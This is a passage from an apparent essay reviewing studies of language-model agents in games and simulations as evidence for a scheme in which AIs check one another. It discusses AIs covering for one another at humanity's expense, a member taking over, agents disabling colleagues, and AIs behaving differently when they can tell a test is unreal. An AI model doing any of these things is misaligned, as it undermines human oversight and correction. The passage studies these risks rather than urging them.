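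An older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), did end with one agent at the centre. Its language-model agents competed for scarce resources and at first robbed one another, but later gave up some freedoms in return for security and formed a cooperative society. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people would create a sovereign in this way. The models had almost certainly encountered his argument in training, so they may have been repeating it.

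AIs may also cooperate too readily to check one another. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, including in a game where rival firms decide how much to produce. Real firms that cooperate to limit production raise prices for their customers, and protective AIs could similarly cover for one another at humanity's expense. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds language models surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest, but poor at games that require coordination. If protective AIs behaved the same way, they might avoid fighting one another but still fail to act together against a member that was taking over.

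All these tests are far from the proposal. The agents were ordinary language models in games, simulated towns and office tasks, and most had no way to gain power permanently or disable a colleague. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) points out that research has concentrated on two-player games and largely neglected how larger groups form coalitions, which is the subject of the formal model of juntas. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) finds that research has also neglected how authority develops over long periods. A closer test would put AIs from different developers in a simulation for months, let them grow stronger and remove one another, and allow humans to intervene. Even then, the AIs might behave differently if they could tell that nothing real was at stake.
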